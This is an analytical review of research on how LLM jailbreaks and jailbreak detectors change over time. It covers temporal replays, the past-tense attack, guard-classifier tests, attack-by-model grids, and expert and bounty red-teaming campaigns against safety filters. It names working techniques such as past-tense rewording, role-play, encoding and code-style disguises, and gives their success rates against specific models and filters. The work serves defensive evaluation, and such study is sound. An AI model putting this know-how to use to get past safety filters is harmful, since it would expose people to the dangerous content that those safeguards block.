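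The researchers then tested both methods on AutoDAN and GCG, two kinds of attack absent from the archive. These attacks use software to search for text that makes a model comply, and the text GCG produces can look like nonsense.

| | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tested | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Prompts that drew a harmful response | 77% | 74% |
| Of those, caught by active monitoring | 51% | 79% |
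| Of those, caught by the retrained detector | 10% | 14% |

Across all prompts, including those that failed, active monitoring caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts, compared with 9% for the detector. For GCG prompts, the rates were 59% and 12%. Piet and colleagues don't state a false alarm rate for this comparison. Most of active monitoring's misses happened in the second step, because GPT-4o-mini had trouble separating the template from the payload when part of the prompt was nonsense.

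The detector must have relied heavily on the wording of familiar exploits, because it missed about nine in ten of the AutoDAN and GCG prompts even though all of them carried harmful requests. The main test left this unclear. Nearly every jailbreak in the archive carried a harmful request and most of the harmless queries did not, so the detector could have learned to spot harmful requests and ignore the exploits.

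The fall from over 99% to 10% or 14% is the largest in the study, but it doesn't show that detection gets worse over time. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) dates AutoDAN to 3 October 2023 in its list of jailbreak papers, and the GCG paper came out in July 2023, so both techniques were public before the archive ended. The detector missed them because it had trained on different types of attack, much as Zaro's network detectors missed whole families they had not seen.

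### A base model newer than the attacks

The detector was trained on jailbreaks from the first month, but it was built on LLaMA 3.2 1B, a language model trained on later data. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* page lists a pretraining cutoff of December 2023, the month the archive ends, and a release date of 25 September 2024, nine months after the last attack in the archive. Meta also included adversarial prompts in the model's safety training.

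The researchers trained the detector only on prompts older than the ones they tested it on, but Meta's pretraining data for the underlying model may include later ones. A detector trained only on jailbreaks from the first month may therefore recognise an October exploit because the exploit, or an article about it, was in the pretraining data.

It is not known whether this happened, and outsiders can't search the pretraining data to find out, because Meta describes it only as a mix of publicly available online data. This problem is common. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tried to check whether detectors of prompt injection had trained on the attacks that researchers use to test them. Only two of the detectors had enough published information to audit, and even for those the search could find only word-for-word copies.

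If the base model's training data included later jailbreaks, the detector probably got worse more slowly than one actually built in March 2023 would have. That makes the observed decline more convincing, since it appeared despite a possible advantage. But it makes the success of self-training less convincing, because self-training needs the detector to label new exploits correctly when they first appear, which would be easier for a model already trained on text about them.

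A newer base model doesn't guarantee good results. PromptGuard, also from 2024, missed 13.1% of the archive's jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate. But it had not trained on the archive's first month, and it could read only 512 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, so the researchers had to split longer prompts.

Researchers could settle the question by repeating the replay with a base model whose training data ended before the first test month. It would need to be about as capable as Llama 3B. Otherwise, if it did worse, researchers couldn't tell whether its age or its ability was responsible. Weaker models lose accuracy faster over time. Without retraining, TinyLlama caught 93.5% of later jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 98.0% for Llama 3B.

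### How much of the archive was new?

The 3,000 prompts from JailbreakChat contain at most 76 exploits, or fewer than two new ones a week on average. The archive has ten of these prompts a day, or about 70 a week, so most probably repeat earlier exploits with new payloads. A detector that is retrained every week has usually trained on an exploit long before that exploit stops appearing in the test.

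The 99.7% detection rate therefore mostly measures how well the detector catches exploits already in circulation. This matters to an operator because people reuse popular jailbreaks. The rate is a much weaker measure of detection in the first few days of a new exploit, when the detector can rely only on the exploit's resemblance to older ones. A miss rate for each exploit's first week would measure this directly, but Piet and colleagues report only totals.

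A retrained detector could also keep a steady average while getting worse at catching a rare technique. Tehabsim and colleagues changed the example prompts that some detectors use for comparison and found that catching more of one type of jailbreak could mean catching fewer of another.

The study also leaves out attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks made for a single harmful task, and it uses automated attacks only in the separate test. These kinds of attack may change at different speeds. Piet and colleagues also assume, as anyone replaying old attacks must, that attackers don't try to get around the detector. An attacker who did might exploit self-training by sending many prompts that the detector wrongly labels as harmless.

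Despite these problems, the study is good evidence that a fixed detector becomes less reliable as popular jailbreaks change, even over less than a year. The size of the decline is much less certain because it depends on a simulated mix of a few dozen exploits. The study also shows that frequent updates can keep a detector effective against gradual changes. It doesn't support the conclusion that jailbreaks in general change slowly enough for self-training to work, and the AutoDAN and GCG results suggest that one unfamiliar technique could defeat self-training.

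### Later studies of changing attacks

Other research offers some indirect support for slow change. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed over two million conversations from six collections. In WildChat, the only collection with dates over a long enough period, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly constant. The chatbot's responses became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to model updates.

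But they counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt whenever the user's message was toxic, whether or not it used a disguise. They measured complexity with properties such as length, vocabulary and how well the text compresses. Jailbreak techniques could change completely without changing any of these properties.

Several later papers propose ways to handle unfamiliar attacks, but they don't repeat the replay on newer data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that flags prompts unlike its training data and then learns from them. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* looks for a new type of attack across a series of prompts, which can reveal a pattern that no single prompt shows. When its two monitors were added to existing filters, they caught a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that had originally succeeded. In this test and the paper's main experiments, the "new"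 attacks were types that the researchers had withheld, regardless of their date.

The researchers could see the miss rate rising only because they had labelled the later jailbreaks. A live service usually has no such labels and may not notice that its filter is failing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a monitor that instead raises an alarm when the distribution of the filter's scores changes. It detected 86.8% of artificial changes, after about 40 prompts on average. But the changed data consisted mostly of harmful prompts and the original data mostly of harmless ones, so the alarm could have been responding to a higher proportion of attacks rather than to newer attacks.

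*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a live version of the replay, a system at the security company Sangfor. The system has updated the company's filter since April 2026, and in two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. Unlike the self-trained detector, it needs a person to confirm each threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, both harmful and harmless.

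Ming and colleagues report that the updated filter outperformed fixed filters on six of these threats. It had trained on artificial examples of the same threats, so the result shows only the value of updating. Only three of the six were jailbreak techniques, including role-play, which was already common in 2023. The other three were kinds of harmful content that the filter had not covered. The researchers have released test sets for all six.

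A longer replay would need reliably dated attacks from after 2023. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* lists 32 jailbreak papers from November 2022 to November 2024, which would extend the period by almost a year. However, its dates are for papers, while the archive's dates are for peaks in popularity, so combining the two would first require choosing one definition of when an attack appeared.

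## Newer attacks run on older models and filters

In a replay, the model underneath the detector may be newer than the attacks. Researchers can avoid this by testing a finished model or filter against an attack that someone wrote or published later. They still choose the attack, and people mostly publish attacks that work, so a high success rate is weak evidence of how often new attacks succeed in general. But it can show that resistance to familiar attacks did not carry over to an unfamiliar one.

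### The past-tense attack of 2024

A well-known early case involves an attack that takes almost no skill. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned harmful requests into questions about how people did the same thing in the past. They took 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten kinds of harm, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one up to 20 times. The attack succeeded on a request if at least one of the answers was unsafe. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rates were:

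| Model | Direct request | Past tense, up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% |

The attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88% partly because the attack made multiple attempts at each request. A single rewrite succeeded on 57% of the requests. The final figure also depends on the judge, and was 65% with Llama-3 70B and 73% with a simple rule-based judge. The rise is still very large by any of these measures.

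The past tense explains only part of the attack's success. When the researchers asked for rewrites in the future tense, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests to GPT-4o but only 5% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So for GPT-4o, much of the effect probably comes from rewording the request and trying repeatedly.

R2D2 did worst, although its developers had trained it to resist GCG, an automated 2023 attack that adds odd-looking text to a request. It also answered far more direct requests than the other models did, so its weakness was not limited to new attacks.

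Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran an older attack on two of the models, using ready-made GCG text. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the results were:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (July 2023) | 47% | 1% |
| Past tense (July 2024) | 47% | 65% |

They conclude that later models can patch known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. That is reasonable, but four numbers are too few to establish it. The GCG text came from a search against a third model, Vicuna, and may transfer better to GPT-3.5 Turbo than to GPT-4o.

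The attack was also less new than its publication date suggests. Crescendo, an attack from April 2024 that builds up to a harmful request over several messages, sometimes ended with a question in the past tense. GPT-4o came out the following month, so its developer could have known about the wording, though the results suggest the model had not learned to refuse requests phrased that way.

### What training on the attack repaired

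Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix the weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned the model on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They also added ordinary conversations to the training data to stop the model from refusing everything.

| Refusals as a share of the training examples | Past-tense attack success | Borderline harmless requests refused |
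|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred examples stopped the attack almost completely, even on requests that were not in the training data. It also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, although the 2% mixture removed two-thirds of the successful attacks with only a small increase in these refusals. Because the training and test prompts used the same technique, it is unclear whether the repaired model would resist a different rewording, such as the future tense.

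The attack still worked on models released after it was published. In September 2024, two months after the attack appeared, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering. The attack succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview and 84% of requests to o1-mini, though the answers were often less specific and so less useful to an attacker. OpenAI's input filters blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

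Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, reproduced the past-tense attack two years later and got a success rate of 83.9% on GPT-4o, close to the original figure. They also ran it on GPT-5.1 as one of five attacks that work by trying many variations. The five averaged 50.9%, but two much newer ones reached 94% and 90%, so the other three, including the past-tense attack, averaged about 23.5%. Later training has probably weakened the attack, but this average doesn't show by how much.

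### Ten guard classifiers and 145 new prompts

Guard classifiers can also do well on familiar attacks and badly on others. Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests this may make it a better choice where new attacks are likely.

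These accuracy figures combine harmful and harmless prompts in different proportions. The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A filter that blocks almost nothing will therefore score much lower on the new set, even if it catches the same share of attacks in both sets.

Young also reports each filter's accuracy on all harmful prompts together, which is enough to estimate the share it caught in each set. The ranges below allow for every possible score on the ten harmless new prompts.

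| Guard classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

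LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, yet it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. The different proportion of harmful prompts in each set accounts for its whole gap, most of ShieldGemma-9B's, and most or all of the small gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Granite-Guardian caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly blocked a third of the harmless ones. A small gap doesn't show that a filter is good, because a filter that blocked prompts at random would have no gap.

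However, the drops in detection for Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B are real. Both were good at catching the public attacks but missed most of the new ones. There are at least three possible reasons.

The first is contamination: many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, so developers could have trained their filters on those exact prompts. Young considers this plausible but notes that the results can't prove it. Some public prompts were still hard for the filters. Across all ten filters, the error rate was 56.9% on the largest collection of real jailbreaks, compared with between 8.9% and 27.8% on JailbreakBench's plainly worded requests.

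The new prompts may also be harder. Many hide a harmful aim behind a believable professional reason. The error rate was 96.8% for those with a business pretext and 76.6% for those with a research pretext. Some prompts are so mild that it is debatable whether a filter should block them. One is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and another is a request to a shop for a late refund after a death in the family. The labellers agreed closely with each other, but the filters' developers may have used a different standard for what to block.

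Novelty is the third possibility and has the least support. Young wrote the prompts after the companies had released the filters, but used older techniques, including false pretexts, fictional scenarios and orders to ignore earlier instructions, all of which were common by 2023. Young also acknowledges choosing styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

The results are therefore good evidence that a high score on public prompts can be misleading, but weak evidence about techniques invented later. Rewording the public jailbreaks without changing the technique or the request would test for contamination. Adding new requests as blunt as JailbreakBench's would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

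Some of the filters were also unreliable in ways unrelated to novelty. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and one other filter sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on how Young worded its instructions. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, so wording is unlikely to explain its drop.

### Grids of models and attacks

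Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare. The conference slides for *Jailbreak Foundry* cite two attacks whose published rates, 82.2% and 88.0%, come from tests on different requests and models. A grid avoids this problem by running every attack on every model with the same requests and judge. If each attack and model has a date, the cells where the attack is newer than the model form a temporal holdout.

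In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 attacks on four Llama models and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful requests. Their judge counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a complete answer to the original request. Success rates generally fell as the models got newer, most clearly within a single family. Huang and colleagues attribute this decline to better safety training.

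The most recent of the 11 attacks dates from October 2024, so every attack in the grid is older than any model released after that. Only earlier models were tested on attacks newer than themselves, and the attacks also succeed more often on those models. The lower success rates on newer models could mean that they are harder to trick in general, or only that developers have trained them against these particular attacks.

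How Huang and colleagues prepared the attacks may also make newer models look safer than they are. They generated the prompts using Llama-2-7B or GPT-4o mini and ran them on all 12 models. Some of these attacks normally adjust the prompt in response to the target model's answers. A prompt adjusted for GPT-4o mini could fail on a newer model even if a prompt adjusted for that model would succeed.

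Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes resisted complicated attacks because they couldn't follow the instructions. A newer, more capable model may therefore be better at refusing but also better at following the instructions in a complicated jailbreak.

### Which cells hold a newer attack?

Fang and colleagues built a larger and more recent grid of ten models and 30 attacks, which first appeared between October 2023 and December 2025. AI agents turned the published papers into working code, and the success rates were close to the published ones on average.

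Counting an attack as newer if it appeared in a later month than the model's first release, 205 of the 300 cells hold a newer attack. The true number may be lower, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. These are the figures for five of the models:

| Model | First release | Newer attacks, out of 30 | Average success rate, all 30 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 30 | 78.8% |
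| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 24 | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | April 2025 | 15 | 71.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | 9 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 | 29.5% |

The models that faced more attacks newer than themselves generally did worse, but the pattern is very uneven. Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-120B came out only four months apart, yet the attacks succeeded nearly eight times as often on Qwen3-14B. GPT-OSS-120B also did better than GPT-5.1, although it is older and faced more of these newer attacks.

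Some individual cells that Fang and colleagues discuss make the role of dates even less clear:

| Model | Attack | Attack first appeared | Newer than the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mousetrap | February 2025 | No | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | RTS-Attack | October 2025 | Yes | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | EquaCode | December 2025 | Yes | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | JAIL-CON-CIT | October 2025 | Yes | 0% |
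| Qwen3-14B | JAIL-CON-CIT | October 2025 | Yes | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | JAIL-CON-CIT | October 2025 | No | 94% |
| GPT-5.1 | AIR | October 2024 | No | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | AIM | June 2025 | No | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | TAP | December 2023 | No | 0% |

The most successful attack on GPT-OSS-120B was six months old when OpenAI released the model, while two of the newer attacks hardly worked. On GPT-5.1, a year-old attack succeeded on 78% of requests.

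JAIL-CON-CIT appeared only a month before GPT-5.1, so the table counts it as an older attack. But OpenAI had probably finished most of the model's safety training by then. If so, the attack was effectively new to the model, and its 94% success rate should be counted with the temporal holdout results. Using the cutoff date of each model's safety-training data would resolve this ambiguity, but companies rarely publish that date.

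The type of disguise may matter more than its age. Three attacks that present the request as code, a database query or another formal structure had an average success rate of 65.2% on GPT-5.1, while attacks that scramble or hide the request averaged 26.0%. On GPT-OSS-120B, the three formal attacks averaged only 2.1%. If formal attacks were more common in one year than another, the grid could show an apparent effect of time on GPT-5.1 but not on GPT-OSS-120B.

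The older GPT models are also at a disadvantage. For 28 of the 30 attacks, the published result that Fang and colleagues set out to reproduce was on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Researchers had already found that these attacks worked on those models, and might not have published them otherwise. The high success rates on GPT-4o are therefore partly due to this selection.

Developers also differ greatly in how well they protect models of about the same age. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models, all available in July 2026 and tested under identical conditions. In a grid with only 10 or 12 models, one unusually careful or careless developer can create an apparent trend.

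### How MLCommons chooses and renews its attacks

A published grid soon goes out of date, and developers can train their models on the attacks in it. To limit such training, Maple and colleagues publish the general categories and overall results of the MLCommons benchmark, but not the particular attacks, the finished prompts or the code. Authorised reviewers can examine these under controlled conditions.

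The benchmark contains 12 attacks, but the researchers left one out of the results because their automated judge couldn't handle it. They sorted single-message jailbreaks into eight categories by how they work and included at least one attack from each. To choose an attack's settings, they tried several options on about 15 practice requests and three models, then kept those that succeeded most often.

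All 12 attacks in the MLCommons benchmark come from research papers, practitioners' reports or community submissions, and some are several years old. A developer that trains its models on public jailbreaks may therefore have trained them against the same techniques without knowing which ones MLCommons uses. MLCommons keeps the exact prompts secret so that models can't be trained on them, which makes the benchmark a reasonable test of new instances of these techniques but a weaker test of new techniques.

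Even so, familiar techniques still work. Role-play and ready-made templates, among the earliest ways to jailbreak chatbots, had the highest rate of unsafe responses in the benchmark, at 35.7%. Encoding tricks and three other categories had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%.

Maple and colleagues plan to cover more techniques in version 1.1 and to draw the underlying requests from a private collection instead of a public one. Renewing the test like this keeps it useful but makes progress harder to measure. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by an average of 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and 7.57 points in version 1.0. The researchers warn against treating the drop as evidence that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. Among the three smaller models in version 1.0, jailbreaks still raised the rate by about 21 points.

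The organisers could keep some attacks and requests unchanged from one version of the benchmark to the next, and rerun some of the old models alongside the new ones. These repeated tests would show how much of a change came from the benchmark itself. The organisers would have to keep the repeated prompts secret for longer.

### Three effects of time, but only two dates

Even a perfect grid would leave a more basic problem. Time can affect the success of a jailbreak in three ways:

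- **Model generation:** newer models may be harder to trick, whatever the attack.
- **Attack vintage:** newer attacks may be stronger, whatever the model.
- **The gap between them:** an attack may work better because it appeared after the model's training.

A temporal holdout is meant to measure the third effect, that of the gap. But the gap is the attack's date minus the model's date, so a grid can't vary it while holding both dates fixed.

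The following invented grid shows why this matters. Each cell gives an attack success rate:

| | Attack from 2023 | Attack from 2024 | Attack from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model from 2023** | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| **Model from 2024** | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| **Model from 2025** | 30% | 40% | 50% |

One explanation is that an attack's success rate depends only on the gap in years between the attack and the model. Under this explanation, an attack from the same year as the model succeeds 50% of the time, and the rate rises by ten points for each year the attack is newer than the model and falls by ten points for each year it is older. Neither the general safety of models nor the skill of attackers would have improved.

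Another explanation is that the gap has no effect, but each year models become ten points harder to trick and attacks become ten points stronger. For the 2023 model and the 2025 attack, both explanations give 50 + 20 = 70. The first adds 20 points because the attack is two years newer than the model, and the second adds them because attacks have had two years to improve. The two explanations also give the same result in every other cell.

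More data of the same kind would not help. Let *M* be the model's date and *A* the attack's date, both in years since 2023, and suppose that each effect follows a straight line:

success rate = *k* + *αM* + *βA* + *γ*(*A* − *M*)

Here *k* is the starting rate, *α* is the effect of model generation, *β* is the effect of attack vintage and *γ* is the effect of the gap. Adding any number *c* to *α* and *γ* and subtracting it from *β* leaves every prediction the same, because the extra terms, *cM* − *cA* + *c*(*A* − *M*), add up to zero. Making this change with *c* = −10 turns the first explanation (*α* = 0, *β* = 0, *γ* = 10) into the second (*α* = −10, *β* = 10, *γ* = 0).

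The explanations also lead to the same predictions for future models and attacks, so an operator who only wants a forecast needn't choose between them, but a developer deciding how to spend its effort must. Training the 2023 model on attacks from 2024 and 2025 should restore much of its resistance if the gap is responsible, but may help very little if attackers have simply become more skilled.

### What would separate them

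Researchers can make progress by assuming that the gap has a particular shape. For example, every attack newer than the model might gain the same advantage, whether it is newer by a month or by two years. The success rate in each model's row would then jump at the first attack newer than that model, which is a different column in each row. Steady improvement in models and attacks can't produce such a jump.

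The four results for GCG and the past-tense attack illustrate the calculation. Suppose that GCG was newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo but older than GPT-4o, and that the past-tense attack was newer than both models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, both attacks were newer than the model and both succeeded 47% of the time, so they were equally strong. On GPT-4o, only the past-tense attack was newer than the model, and it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 1% for GCG. Under these assumptions, being newer than the model raised the success rate by 64 percentage points.

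That estimate depends on which version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was used in the comparison. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned a version from January 2024, six months after GCG appeared. If they used the same version in the comparison, GCG was older than both models. Under the estimate's assumptions, the past-tense attack should then have had the same advantage over GCG on both. The difference was zero on one model and 64 points on the other, so the assumptions would be wrong.

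The calculation also assumes that no attack suits one model especially well, which is untrue of many attacks. JAIL-CON-CIT, which is newer than both models, succeeded on 100% of requests to Qwen3-14B and none to GPT-OSS-120B. Averaging over many attacks and models reduces this problem only if how well an attack suits a model is unrelated to their dates. The two are probably related, because researchers develop attacks against the models available at the time.

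A better approach is to change the training data while keeping both dates fixed. A developer could train two copies of a model, only one of them on a set of recent attacks, and then run those attacks on both. Any difference would come from training on the attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo was a small experiment of this kind, and the success rate fell from 74% to between 0% and 24%. Training exposure clearly made a large difference for that attack and model.

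Outside researchers usually can't retrain a leading model, but they could control which attacks are published. They could collect newly invented techniques, publish a random half, and keep the rest secret. A year or two later, they would test both halves on models released in the meantime. Because both halves would date from the same period, if the published techniques worked less well than the secret ones, the likely reason would be that developers had trained against them. The secret half would also show whether newer models had become harder to trick in general.

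## Live attempts to break released systems, and how fast defences recover

In a red-teaming campaign, people write attacks to get past the particular system being tested, which isn't true of the attacks in a published grid. The organiser sets up a model with its filters, decides which harmful questions count, and lets hired experts, bounty hunters or the general public attack it.

Live attack campaigns are the closest thing to a prospective test, because the defence exists first and attackers can see how it responds and try again. They still differ from real use because the organiser chooses the topics and the closing date, and the system may be a trial version that the developer changes before release.

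### What the UK institute timed

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Between 2024 and 2025, the time an expert needed to break a model's defences rose 40-fold, from 10 minutes for the earlier model to over seven hours for the later one. Both attacks concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The times cover the expert's work up to having an attack that made the model comply with a high share of the requests it should refuse. Compliance alone doesn't show that a novice could use the answers.

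The two figures also measure the time taken for different tasks. The expert found and applied an already public attack on the earlier model, but had to develop a new one for the later model. The comparison is therefore good evidence that easy public attacks had stopped working. It is weaker evidence of how much harder it had become to develop a new attack, because the expert didn't need to develop one for the earlier model.

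In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies calls time to break a "pretty rough metric" and gives timings that vary greatly with what the tester asks for. One model took roughly five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

Davies says the institute's team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. An hour of expert time in 2025 may therefore be a harder test than an hour in 2024, in which case the 40-fold figure underestimates how much defences improved.

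Models did not become much more robust just by becoming more capable. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the progress to companies' work on their defences.

### Why testers count effort instead of successes

Cunningham and colleagues describe a campaign in which attackers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 serious vulnerabilities. The success rate of about 0.002% understates the danger, because most of those queries were experiments on the way to an attack that worked. If the attackers had needed twice as many queries to find the same 13 vulnerabilities, the success rate would have halved, but the attacks would have been just as dangerous.

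Once somebody has a universal jailbreak, they can reuse it with little effort, so their success rate jumps from almost zero to a high level. The effort needed to reach the first success is therefore a more useful measure of protection than the average success rate over all attempts.

No single unit perfectly measures an attacker's effort. Hours are usually the attackers' own estimates, and an automated tool can keep running unattended. Query counts are exact, but a tool can send thousands of queries with little effort. Effort can also be measured in money. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. If a skilled person needs 50 hours to find a good one, the top bounty works out at $520 an hour.

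The organiser also has to decide what counts as a success. In the campaigns Cunningham and colleagues describe, an answer passed if it scored at least half as many points for detail as an answer from an unguarded model. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five of eight questions.

Such partial successes may become more dangerous as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lost on science questions under 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost only 7.7%. Two systems that take the same time to break can therefore give attackers very different amounts of help.

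### Anthropic's campaigns against its own filters

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

The company then opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even people who had got through seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work for the last one.

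These attackers saw an automatic grader's score for each answer, which a real attacker would not have. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Someone without a grader or expert knowledge might not notice that an answer was wrong or incomplete.

Later campaigns compared successive designs of the filters:

| Design | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
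|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version of that filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |

The rate of serious vulnerabilities halved between the first design and the second, but with only 15 vulnerabilities in total, the drop could be due to chance. The second design received about a quarter of the queries, so if both designs had been equally hard to break, it would be expected to have three or four of the 15. It had two, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

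Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty payments for the two-stage version, so that row is not strictly comparable with the others. The two-stage version had the same rate per query as the second design, but attackers found its serious vulnerabilities sooner, after 33 hours on average.

The final design added a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no one got detailed answers to all eight questions, and the design had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of the systems tested.

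### What it means when nobody succeeds

A campaign without a success doesn't show that a system is unbreakable, but it can put a limit on how easy the system is to break. Suppose that attackers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of *λ* per hour, that the rate never changes, and that each hour is independent of the others. The probability of finding none in *T* hours is then *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which there would have been only a 5% chance of finding nothing:

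*e*<sup>−*λT*</sup> = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

If nobody succeeds in 300 hours, the upper bound on the rate is 3/300, or about one universal jailbreak per 100 hours. After 1,700 hours without a success, it falls to about one per 570 hours. Even at a rate of one per 100 hours, attackers would still have about a 10% chance of succeeding within the first ten hours.

A single success isn't very informative either. Suppose testers timed one break of each of two equally robust systems. Under the same assumptions, the longer time would be at least 40 times the shorter in about one of every 20 such comparisons.

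It is doubtful that every hour of attack has the same chance of success. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) puts the collective effort against Anthropic's early classifiers at 3,700 hours, an average of at most about 11 hours for each of the 339 people in the public challenge who passed the first question. Most of those hours were probably people's first 33, so at a constant rate some of the four winners would probably have finished within 33 hours, but none did. If an attack takes 33 hours to develop, 30 people who each spend ten hours will not find it, even though they spend 300 hours in total.

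The hours are not independent either, because many people start with the same public techniques. If half of a 300-hour campaign repeats ideas that other participants have already ruled out, the useful effort is 150 hours, and the bound doubles to one per 50 hours.

A bound also applies only to attackers like the participants. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

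Attackers also learn from one campaign to the next. They found no universal jailbreak in the first 3,000 hours, which implied a rate of at most about one per 1,000 hours. In the later campaign against filters of the same general design, attackers found four, after an average of 27 hours each. They had probably improved, but Anthropic had also changed the filters. Anthropic had warned that its production classifiers might be less robust because they were smaller than the ones in the early campaigns and had to raise fewer false alarms.

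### New techniques or new combinations?

Red-teaming campaigns produce new attacks, but many of these combine older techniques. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 encode the request and the answer, an approach that researchers had described by 2023. Others use role-play or text found by automated search, which are equally old. The most complicated ones combine several methods. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers attacking live safeguards, so the set is better evidence of what working attackers do than a list of academic papers would be. But Zhu and colleagues chose it to cover a broad range of attacks, so it can't show how common each technique is.

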